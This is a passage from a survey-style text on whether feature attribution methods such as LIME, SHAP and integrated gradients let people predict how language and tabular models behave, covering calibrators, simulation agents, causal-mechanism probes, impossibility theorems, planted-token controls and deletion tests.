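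The calibrator also gives only a coarse ranking of attribution methods. LIME beats SHAP on all three datasets, but by at most 1.0 point of accuracy. Ye and Durrett suggest that SHAP does worse because it gives so much weight to copies of the input with only a few words left, which may not be meaningful text.

They ran the same test on a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They applied it to QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and MRPC (deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases). On QNLI the model was right only about half the time.

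| Information given to the calibrator | QNLI accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 56.7 | 71.5 |
| The same, plus token properties | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| The same, plus SHAP attributions | 74.2 | 73.5 |

Both tasks have only two possible labels, so predicting whether the model is right is equivalent to solving the task. If the model answers "yes" and the calibrator predicts that this is wrong, the calibrator is also predicting that the correct answer is "no". On QNLI, a calibrator can do well by checking whether the question and the sentence share nouns, whatever the model did. This explains how token properties could add 17.3 points while LIME added only 1.0. Without the baseline, 75.0% would look like strong evidence for the attributions.

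If the calibrator had found a general relation between attributions and errors, it should also work on datasets it was not trained on. It does slightly better than the model's confidence when transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The LIME calibrator trained on HotpotQA has an AUC of 77.9 on TriviaQA, against 76.7 for the model's confidence, and the one trained on TriviaQA has 77.0 on HotpotQA, against 75.7. But the calibrator trained on adversarial SQuAD, where attributions had helped most, scored only 71.4 on HotpotQA and 72.9 on TriviaQA, worse than the model's confidence. The rule about names seems to describe well how this model fails under one kind of attack but to be of little use for predicting its other failures.

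### An algorithm in place of the user

A calibrator predicts only whether the model is right. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generalise the idea to any question that a user might use an explanation to answer. They aim to screen explanations before running a study with people. They train a small neural network, which they call an agent, on many examples of what a participant would see, each paired with the correct answer to the participant's question. The agent's accuracy on new examples measures how much the explanation reveals about the answer.

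The researchers tested this on tables of numbers instead of text. One task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if a particular input rose. Another was to determine whether the training data was faulty because missing ages had been filled in with the average age. The researchers also recruited 20 people for each type of explanation and compared their accuracy with the agent's.

| Question | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
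|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Was the training data faulty? | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Neither LIME nor SHAP is more informative in general, because each is better for one of the two questions. The first question, which participants saw as a puzzle about furniture prices, shows why most clearly. Suppose a table's price rises with its length up to 120 cm and then falls. A 125 cm table still costs more than average, so SHAP gives its length a positive score, even though a longer table would be cheaper. LIME fits a straight line to the prices of similar tables, and that line has a negative slope.

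People can easily confuse these two meanings. Participants in a pilot study read that a positive score means a measurement contributes to a high price. Many took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price. The agent doesn't start with such an assumption, because it only fits the relation in the training examples.

An agent's high accuracy shows that the explanation contains the information in some form, but not that people can extract it or that the information describes the model's reasoning. With the better explanation, the agent beat people by about 30 points on both questions. Chen and colleagues also trained agents to predict a model's output from an input and its explanation. Without explanations, the agents reached 85.7% accuracy after 100 examples. LIME explanations raised this to 100% when they included LIME's estimate of the model's prediction, but only to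 91.8% when they gave just the feature weights. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, so an agent can recover the output by adding them. More capable learners are better at exploiting this kind of label leakage.

Low accuracy can come from the learner rather than the attribution method. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a set of decision trees for the question about rising output, the trees scored 48% with LIME after 16 training examples and 99.6% after 64. With only 16 examples, LIME would have seemed worthless for this question. A negative result is therefore convincing only if more data and other types of learner don't change it. Chen and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences between agents, which may not carry over to people.

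### Starting from parts that control the answer

A classifier with many features may rely on some that correlate with correct answers in its training data but not elsewhere. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, try to prevent this by using only parts of the language model's internal state that have been shown to control its answer. Their method uses internal states rather than attributions to words, but it raises the same question of how to turn an account of the model's workings into a prediction.

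To find such a part, researchers need a hypothesis about the steps by which the model solves a task. For the task of naming a city's country, the hypothesis is simply that the model works out the country and then states it. They run the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and copy part of the source's internal state into the base:

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer, and R picks out a few directions in it. Training adjusts R so that the copied part makes the model give the source's country on the base prompt. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of copies that have this effect.

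Counterfactual simulation then uses this part to judge a new answer:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and note its answer, for example "Peru".
2. Copy the part that carries the country into k other prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.
3. Count how many of these now produce "Peru", and divide by k.

If 15 of 16 prompts switch to "Peru", the score is 0.94 and the answer is probably right. If only four do, the score is 0.25, and the model's answer may have come from something else in the prompt, such as a country mentioned in an earlier example. The method doesn't require knowing the correct country.

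Value probing avoids the extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to predict the country from the same part of the internal state, using prompts the model answers correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely country. A low score means the internal state is close to the boundary between two countries or unlike anything in the training examples.

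Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B with five tasks:

- naming the person in a sentence whose name is not repeated;
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits;
- naming a city's country;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects;
- obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter.

They altered each task's prompts in two ways that should not change how to solve the task. The table shows one alteration per task. Each cell gives the AUC on the usual prompts, then on the altered ones. AUC here is the ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. The ordinary probe is a classifier trained to predict correctness from the internal state at the last token of the prompt.

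| Task and alteration | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, now Chinese | 0.935, 0.767 | 0.822, 0.607 | 0.999, 0.997 |
| Prices, with another currency sign | 0.793, 0.631 | 0.955, 0.627 | 0.907, 0.856 |
| Countries, after examples from one country | 0.796, 0.693 | 0.895, 0.858 | 0.908, 0.931 |
| MMLU, with a misleading extra option | 0.810, 0.770 | 0.804, 0.694 | 0.785, 0.810 |
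| Harry Potter, with a reworded prompt | 0.682, 0.739 | 0.940, 0.648 | 0.919, 0.772 |

On the usual prompts, the ordinary probe often does as well as counterfactual simulation or better. When the prompts change, counterfactual simulation does better, and it was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings. Huang and colleagues report that it improved AUC over earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. Value probing was usually weaker, with an AUC of only 0.603 on the usual city prompts.

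The method needs a hypothesis about how the model solves the task, and for most uses of a language model nobody has one. MMLU questions on law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format, so the researchers could only look for the part of the model that represents the position of the chosen option. With this limited hypothesis, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's confidence on the usual MMLU prompts.

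An independent test on computer code had more mixed results. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models whether their own programs were correct, and tried to predict when these verdicts were right. They trained the predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while value probing's fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. For gpt-oss-20b, neither of Huang and colleagues' methods was significantly better than the best alternative. When the predictors for Qwen3-Coder were trained on one set of programming problems, LiveCodeBench, and tested on another, BigCodeBench, every trained method did worse than chance.

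To find where the improvement came from, Campos and colleagues also tested the same number of random directions. These predicted Qwen3-Coder's verdicts much less well than the learned ones, so the choice of directions matters. But a part can carry a verdict to the output even if the model reached that verdict by mistake, so a part that controls the verdict may not help predict whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the chosen part changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet that part predicted whether the verdict was right no better than random directions did.

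### Rules that fit the task

The predictors for code had learned in large part to recognise hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder had an AUC of about 0.62 under a change of language, and the causal methods lost their advantage. As with QNLI, the score credits the explanation for what the rule learned about the task.

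The same doubt applies to a newer method similar to the calibrator. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) compute attributions between a model's internal features instead of its input words, which gives a network of weighted links for each step of reasoning. They summarise each network in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect, and train a set of decision trees on these numbers to predict whether the step is correct. The method reached an AUC of 92.5% on arithmetic, against 76.5% for the best alternative, and 70.2% on school mathematics problems, against 62.6%.

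The alternatives in that comparison used the model's confidence or its internal states, and none was a classifier trained on simple properties of the text, such as the size of the numbers. Harder sums probably produce both more errors and different networks, so some of the advantage could come from recognising hard sums. But Zhao and colleagues have evidence that the networks contain information about more than difficulty, because they used them to find individual features and corrected faulty steps by adjusting those features.

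One way to deal with this is to score predictions only on examples that the task alone cannot separate, as Campos and colleagues did by comparing programs for the same problem. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this can make in *Did the Model Use That?*, which studies whether a model correctly reports that a user's suggestion changed its answer. The trivial rule of assuming that the suggestion mattered whenever the answer matches it has a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89 (0.50 is chance). Among answers that match the suggestion, where a user would need the report, the rule is at chance because it gives the same answer every time.

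Another way is to build the score without correctness labels. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes a causal robustness margin based on how well an answer withstands interference with the model's internal state. Correct answers had larger margins on average in every model and dataset tested. Because the score wasn't trained to predict correctness, training on labels couldn't have taught it which questions are hard, although difficulty could still affect the margin itself.

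A hand-written rule is better than a learned one for testing whether readers interpret an attribution correctly. It also works with 50 examples, too few to train a forest on 163 features. A learned rule is better for testing whether the scores contain any usable information, provided that the same learner is also run without them. Applying both to the same attributions would be more informative than applying either alone. If only the learned rule succeeds, either the scores contain information that readers need to interpret differently, or the learned rule relies on a leak.

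The published results can't be used to compare the hand-written rule with the random forest, because the two were tested on different predictions. On adversarial SQuAD, LIME with the hand-written rule reached 67.7% at predicting whether the model keeps its answer under every attack, while LIME with the random forest reached 70.3% at predicting whether one answer is right.

Most work on learned rules predicts correctness, which is easier to label than the effect of an edit. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It proposes a competition to predict, from a model's internals, whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still solve it after changes such as different numbers. In the organisers' trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on internal states was right 58% of the time and one trained on signs of the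 model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

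## Can a correctly computed attribution still give a wrong prediction?

A prediction may be wrong because the attribution scores misrepresent the model. The scores may also be accurate but not measure what the linking heuristic requires, or the format may omit relevant information, such as the order of two words. All three faults lower S-ACC, so a researcher can't identify the cause from a single S-ACC value. We can identify it if the model is small enough to work out by hand, because we then know what it does with every input.

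### A low score for an input that matters

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a model with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

output = 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the sum is 0.55, so the output is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.10, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to 0.45. Either edit flips the output. Mothilal and colleagues report these scores:

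| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| WachterCF | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

WachterCF and DiCE search for small edits that flip the output, then score each input by the share of those edits that change that input. Both methods rate the two inputs about equally. A linking heuristic with a threshold of 0.40 wrongly predicts from the SHAP scores that x₂ is irrelevant.

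Yet SHAP's scores are correct by its own definition. Suppose that a missing input takes a random value between 0 and 1. The chance that the output is 1 is then about 0.03 if both inputs are missing, 0.50 if we know only that x₁ = 1, 0.11 if we know only that x₂ = 1, and 1 if we know both. Averaging over the two orders in which we could learn the inputs gives:

x₁: ½ × (0.50 − 0.03) + ½ × (1 − 0.11) = 0.68

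x₂: ½ × (0.11 − 0.03) + ½ × (1 − 0.50) = 0.29

These are very close to the published scores. x₂ scores low because half of its random replacements are 0.5 or more, which keeps the output at 1. The edit, however, sets x₂ to 0. If we compute SHAP with 0 as the value of a missing input, both inputs score 0.50 and the same threshold predicts both flips.

Sarpong and Commey ask studies to state their reference value, among other choices. A linking heuristic that ignores the reference value may use scores that describe one edit to predict the effect of a different edit.

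Mothilal and colleagues explain the mismatch in terms of necessity and sufficiency. An input is necessary if changing it alone flips the output, and sufficient if the output stays the same whatever happens to the other inputs. In the example, x₁ and x₂ are each necessary but not sufficient. They argue that LIME and SHAP lean towards measuring sufficiency, while editing a single input tests necessity.

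They also tested this on real data. For a model of German credit applicants with 20 features, they tried to flip the output by changing only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. This worked less than half of the time, while changing only the other 17 features almost always worked. The comparison is uneven because 17 features offer far more ways to flip an output than one does. A network that predicts hospital admissions from 222 features gives better evidence against the ranking itself, because changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many flips as changing the first or the second. In most other cases, changing a higher-ranked feature did produce more flips.

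### The same scores for different behaviour

Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so deleting one input at a time gives both a score of 0, but removing both changes the output. The same problem arises when a film review says "superb and moving" and either word is enough for a model to classify the review as positive.

The table compares this model with two others, using 0 for a missing input. When every input is 0 or 1, the earlier model is the same as "x₁ and x₂".

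| Model | Remove one input | Remove both | Deletion scores | Shapley values | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | flips | flips | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| x₁ or x₂ | stays | flips | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Always 1 | stays | stays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

No rule based on deletion scores can predict what happens when both inputs are removed, because deletion gives "or" the same scores as a model that ignores its inputs. Shapley values are the same for "and" as for "or", so no rule based on them can predict what happens when one input is removed. Neither a different threshold nor the learned classifiers of the previous section would help.

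The pair score in the last column does distinguish the three models. It measures how far the effect of the two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

pair score = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The attribution format causes the error here, because a separate number for each input leaves out how the inputs combine. Similarly, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions with one score per feature fail on extremely simple functions, while attributions that score groups of features can succeed.

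### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this kind of failure can affect a whole family of methods. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline (or its average output, if there are many baselines).
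- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two functions, its scores are the sums of the scores for those functions.
- A rich enough class of models: the user can't rule out in advance models that have the same outputs at the baseline and the input but behave differently near the input. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

In the theorem, the user runs a hypothesis test on whether the model behaves in a certain way, for instance whether its output will rise if one feature rises slightly. They answer "yes" or "no" by applying any linking heuristic they like to the attribution. The heuristic's sensitivity is how often it answers "yes" when the behaviour is present, and its specificity is how often it answers "no" when the behaviour is absent. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity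 of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. By the theorem, no heuristic can get this sum above 1 in the worst case over the class of models.

Two models that each take a single input, x, show how a correct attribution can give a wrong prediction. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line that passes through 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. If x rises to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.9. Predicting from a score of 1 that the output will rise is therefore right for A and wrong for B, and predicting that it will fall is wrong for A.

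With many inputs, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so the proof also needs linearity. We can add B − A, a function of one feature, to any model. This function is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so its scores total 0. SHAP and integrated gradients give a score of 0 to every feature a function doesn't use, so the one feature it does use must also score 0. By linearity, adding B − A leaves all the model's scores unchanged but changes how the model responds to that feature. Adding a large enough multiple of B − A can turn a rising response into a falling one.

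The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't show that SHAP will fail on a particular trained model, and it is consistent with the 72% that SHAP and integrated gradients reached on the yes/no questions. Bilodeau and colleagues did find, however, that both methods came close to random guessing in experiments. Several kinds of prediction also escape the theorem:

- If the model is linear, each feature has the same effect everywhere, so the scores do determine its behaviour.
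- If the change is extremely small, the gradient gives the answer directly.
- If the edit replaces the whole input with the baseline, the sum of the scores is exactly the change in output.
- LIME, deletion and DiffMask are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Nor does it cover the layer-by-layer attention method, whose scores can add up to more than the output. They can still fail in other ways, as deletion does with "or".

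Users can also run the model on the edited input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, because repeated model runs may then answer the question better than an attribution. On the yes/no questions, three extra runs show whether the answer changes and take far less work than computing a layer-by-layer attribution. An attribution could save work there only if it helped with many edits that nobody had yet listed.

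*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for features that carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features of such a pair, so a ranking faithful to each model has to change when someone retrains the model. A ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features tied. The researchers checked the core proof by computer. The limit affects predictions carried over from one trained model to another, but not tests on a single fixed model.

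### Misread scores in practice

DiffMask's poor results in the 2021 comparison may be due to the heuristic, which adds up each token's probability of being kept as if it were an amount of influence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that another heuristic, or a model trained on many altered inputs, might get better predictions from DiffMask. For the hypothesis that the model compares two properties, one alternative heuristic is to use the lowest score among the property words, since a comparison needs both properties. The published S-ACC is therefore not enough to conclude that DiffMask misrepresents the model.

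Reordering the paragraphs often changed the model's answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to favour certain positions, because the answer tends to be in the first paragraph. No heuristic could have predicted the effect of reordering from the attributions, because a score for each token or pair of tokens doesn't describe what happens when the same tokens move.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) shows how much a summary of the scores can matter. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder had 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film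 review is positive, and averaged each feature's SHAP score over many sentences. They then increased the features in GPT-2 one at a time and measured how far each increase shifted the model's next-word prediction from "awful" towards "wonderful".

The table shows the rank correlation between each set of scores and the measured effects of 116 features.

| Scores | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
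|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP score | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Classifier's weight | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |

SHAP predicted the size of an effect modestly and its direction not at all. The formula for a linear classifier suggests why:

average SHAP score = weight × (average activation in the scored sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, and its sign is mostly due to chance. Multiplying the weight by this difference therefore flips the weight's sign more or less at random, and that sign is needed to predict the direction of the effect. If so, SHAP described the classifier correctly, and averaging signed scores was the wrong way to predict the effect of increasing a feature.

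Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar result when they compared averaged and unaveraged scores. Among active features, the scores for a single sentence had a correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effects in that sentence, against −0.311 for the averaged scores. But the better choice depends on what one wants to predict, because the averaged scores predicted the size of the effects better when the classifier was a small neural network (0.371 against 0.077).

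The correlations may also be weak because SHAP explained the classifier, while the test measured GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model. But even a perfect account of the classifier could predict GPT-2's behaviour poorly.

SHAP's performance also depended on the kind of edit. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP's AUC for identifying the features whose activation changed was 0.792. When they deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.520, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

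Attribution methods can agree with each other and still predict effects poorly. For the neural-network classifier, the rankings by SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the measured sizes of the effects.

### Preferences in the methods themselves

Sometimes the scores themselves seem to be at fault. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and its 2024 successor, ModernBERT, on 20-token sequences with random labels. In one dataset, the sequences contained only full stops and commas. Nothing in such data predicts the label, so the highest-scoring token should appear about equally often at each position.

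The researchers measured how far the attributions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, the distance was 0.66 for plain gradients, which strongly favoured the start of the sequence. It was only 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME, but integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. On average, the newer ModernBERT showed less position bias than BERT on two of the three artificial datasets and the same on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

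Kamp and colleagues then had the models detect statements about causes in real text. Each positive example contained three such sentences, and the dataset included all six orders of them. If one sentence has the strongest signal, the top-scoring token should fall in each of the three positions equally often. BERT's scores were slightly skewed towards the last sentence, although its F1 was above 98%.

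This evidence doesn't fully separate bias in the method from bias in the model. A network trained on random labels may really react more to early tokens, in which case plain gradients would be correct. Kamp and colleagues reply that six methods gave different results for the same network, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. But SHAP and deletion also disagree about "x₁ or x₂", and both are correct by their own definitions, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a method is wrong.

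Either way, a linking heuristic's factor f will be higher when the tokens in P happen to be in positions where the method tends to give high scores. The two most common measures of faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, were near zero for all six methods on the random data and did not reveal the bias.

### Matching the method to the question

Defenders of attribution methods can accept all of this. They reply that scores mislead when nobody has specified the question, and that researchers can choose or adapt a method to suit a well-defined question. Mothilal and colleagues take this view and warn against assuming that there is one best way to explain a model.

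*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) adapts SHAP to questions about what would have to change to get a different output. It takes its reference values from counterfactuals, which are inputs similar to the original that produce a different output. For the model 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5 and the input (1, 1), two counterfactuals are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Compared with (0, 1), x₁ gets all the credit for the output, and compared with (1, 0), x₂ does. Averaging the two comparisons gives each feature a score of ½, so x₂ no longer looks irrelevant. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, Shapley values computed from counterfactuals are equivalent to an importance score based on how often the counterfactuals change each feature.

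A score of ½ still doesn't show whether to raise or lower x₂, and the 2021 paper recommends adding the direction of the change to the explanation. The new reference also doesn't solve the problem with "x₁ or x₂". The only counterfactual in that case is (0, 0), and SHAP again gives each feature ½. Choosing a better reference corrects a mismatch between the scores and the edit, but one score per feature still can't show how features act in combination.

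The question also determines whether a score counts as an error. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients for giving weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the prediction target. Suppose that one microphone records speech and a background hum, while another records only the hum. A good model subtracts the second recording from the first. The hum contains no information about the speech, so a high score for it would mislead someone looking for inputs that do. But changing the hum recording changes the model's output, so the same score is right for someone predicting the model's behaviour.

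### Controls with a known cause

If researchers test each method with only one heuristic, they can't tell whether a bad result comes from the method or from a poor match between the method and the heuristic. It is better to apply several heuristics to every method, such as the sum, the mean and the lowest score in P. If one heuristic does badly with every method, the heuristic is the likely problem. Researchers have reason to suspect a method if it does badly with every heuristic while other methods succeed. They have to choose the heuristics before the test and report every result, not only the best.

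A positive control helps further, because it tests a method on a model whose true cause the researchers know. Bastings and colleagues, whose planted tokens appeared earlier as a test of how to handle minus signs, set out a procedure for building one:

1. Choose a rule, such as "this artificial token means that the label is positive".
2. Add examples that follow the rule to a real training set (they made theirs 20% larger), and build a test set in which every label follows the rule.
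3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly 100% on the test set and the second only 50%. This confirms that the first model uses the planted tokens and that nothing else in the text gives the label away.
5. Compute attributions for the first model, and count how often the planted tokens rank at the top.

They planted three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In another, a token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for long film reviews.

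| Model | Method | One token | Token with context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99% | 67% | 80% |
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 99% | 77% | 71% |

All five look almost perfect on the one-token rule but differ widely on the others, so a control should be about as complex as the behaviour researchers want to predict. These results come from one training run per model, and the models are older ones that only choose between two labels.

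A method can also rank the right tokens at the top without making the model's behaviour predictable. With the ordered-pair rule, swapping the two tokens flips the label, but a reader can't infer this from a heat map that highlights both. Bastings and colleagues didn't score predictions about such edits, though their models would be suitable for this. The method is at fault if it fails to find the planted tokens, but if it finds them and the prediction about deleting or swapping them is still wrong, the fault lies with the heuristic or the format.

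Even a method that passes may be responding to the wrong thing. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. The resulting network's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals, which shows that the network relied on it. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark and so appeared to succeed.

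But the same methods also highlighted the watermark for networks that had seen it equally often on cats and dogs, and for networks that had never seen it in training. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. A filter that detects edges without using any network produced similar maps.

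The highlights on the other networks were partly accurate as accounts of behaviour. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one, so the watermark did affect their output. But the effect was small, and the attributions were barely different from those produced by real reliance on the watermark.

A positive control therefore needs a matching negative control, in which the same tokens are present but the model has not learned to use them. Bastings and colleagues already trained such a model on the original data, but they used it only to check accuracy. Computing attributions for that model too would show whether a method gives planted tokens a high score just because they are unusual.

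## Which altered inputs make a fair test?

In most comparisons of attribution methods, researchers delete or mask the words that a method scored highest, run the model again and measure how far its confidence falls. If the words mattered, the fall should be large. These tests don't need annotators to write counterfactuals, so they can cover thousands of examples. But a text without its most important words is unlike anything the model will receive in use, and often unlike anything in its training data.

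### Deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with evidence marked by people, define two scores. Let x be the input, r the highest-scoring words, and p the model's probability for its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Removing the two words the attribution ranks highest lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only those two words lowers it to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.10. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the chosen words, and low sufficiency, because it depends on little else.

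Both scores depend on how many words r contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over several sizes, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without rₖ)], over k from 0 to K

They use five sizes, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so K is 5. The set r₀ is empty and adds nothing. If the falls at the five sizes are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, AOPC is 1.70/6, or about 0.28. (Some papers use the same name for the average fall at a single size.)

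These numbers mean little unless they are compared with those for a random ordering of the words. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On a dataset of sentence pairs, keeping only the words with the highest attention weights reduced the model's confidence more (by 0.583) than keeping random words did (0.487).

### Three objections

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object to three common ways of judging attributions, including deletion tests.

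They first argue against treating human annotations as the right answer. They trained BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages, and then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its answer 64.0% of the time. An attribution that gave the question almost no weight would look absurd to an annotator, but it might be accurate for this model. However, an empty question is a strange input, so the model may have guessed in a way that it doesn't when it has a question. Agreement with people and deletion scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. On ERASER's film reviews, attention weights matched the human marks better than LIME did, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness.

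The second objection is that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. The simplest attribution method scores a word by deleting it and recording the fall in the model's confidence. A test that does the same thing measures how closely other methods resemble this one.

To demonstrate this, Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a BERT model that classifies film reviews:

- Leave-one-out is the word-by-word deletion just described.
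- Marg replaces a word with the alternatives that BERT considers likely, and averages the outputs.
- HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with padding, a token that normally only fills empty space.

They then varied the edit in the test. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Edit used in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
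| Replace the important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method wins when the test uses its own kind of edit. The test in the third row also removes unimportant words instead of important ones, so padding alone may not explain HEDGE's win, and the lead in the second row is small. Even so, a researcher could make any of the three methods look best by choosing a respectable test that favours it.

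Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank attribution methods this way. Taken literally, their argument would also rule out realistic counterfactuals, since replacing "documentary" with "romance" is just another edit, and a method built around such replacements would probably predict their effects best. But the two tests have different purposes. A deletion test uses the fall in confidence as a stand-in for how much a word mattered, which nobody can observe, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one stand-in to another. In a counterfactual test, the goal is to predict the model's answer to the edited text. If a method scores best because it suits that edit, the ranking is fair, although it may not hold for other edits.

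The third objection is that a model may reach the same label in a different way after synonyms replace a few words, so a change in a method's scores doesn't by itself show that the method is unreliable, as some researchers have concluded. Ju and colleagues tested this with a two-part model, in which one part selects 20% of the words in a review and the other classifies the review from those words alone. They searched for synonyms that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the label. In 31.8% of reviews, replacing 10% of the words made the model select none of the words it had selected before, even counting synonyms as the same word. Replacing 20% did this in 50.5% of reviews.

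The search looked for the worst cases, so ordinary edits should disturb a model less. But if an edit makes the model work differently, even a perfect account of how it processed the base example can give the wrong prediction.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deletion also produces out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. Critics usually object that nobody can tell whether the model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the text was strange. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) finds this argument too weak because, for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the fall.

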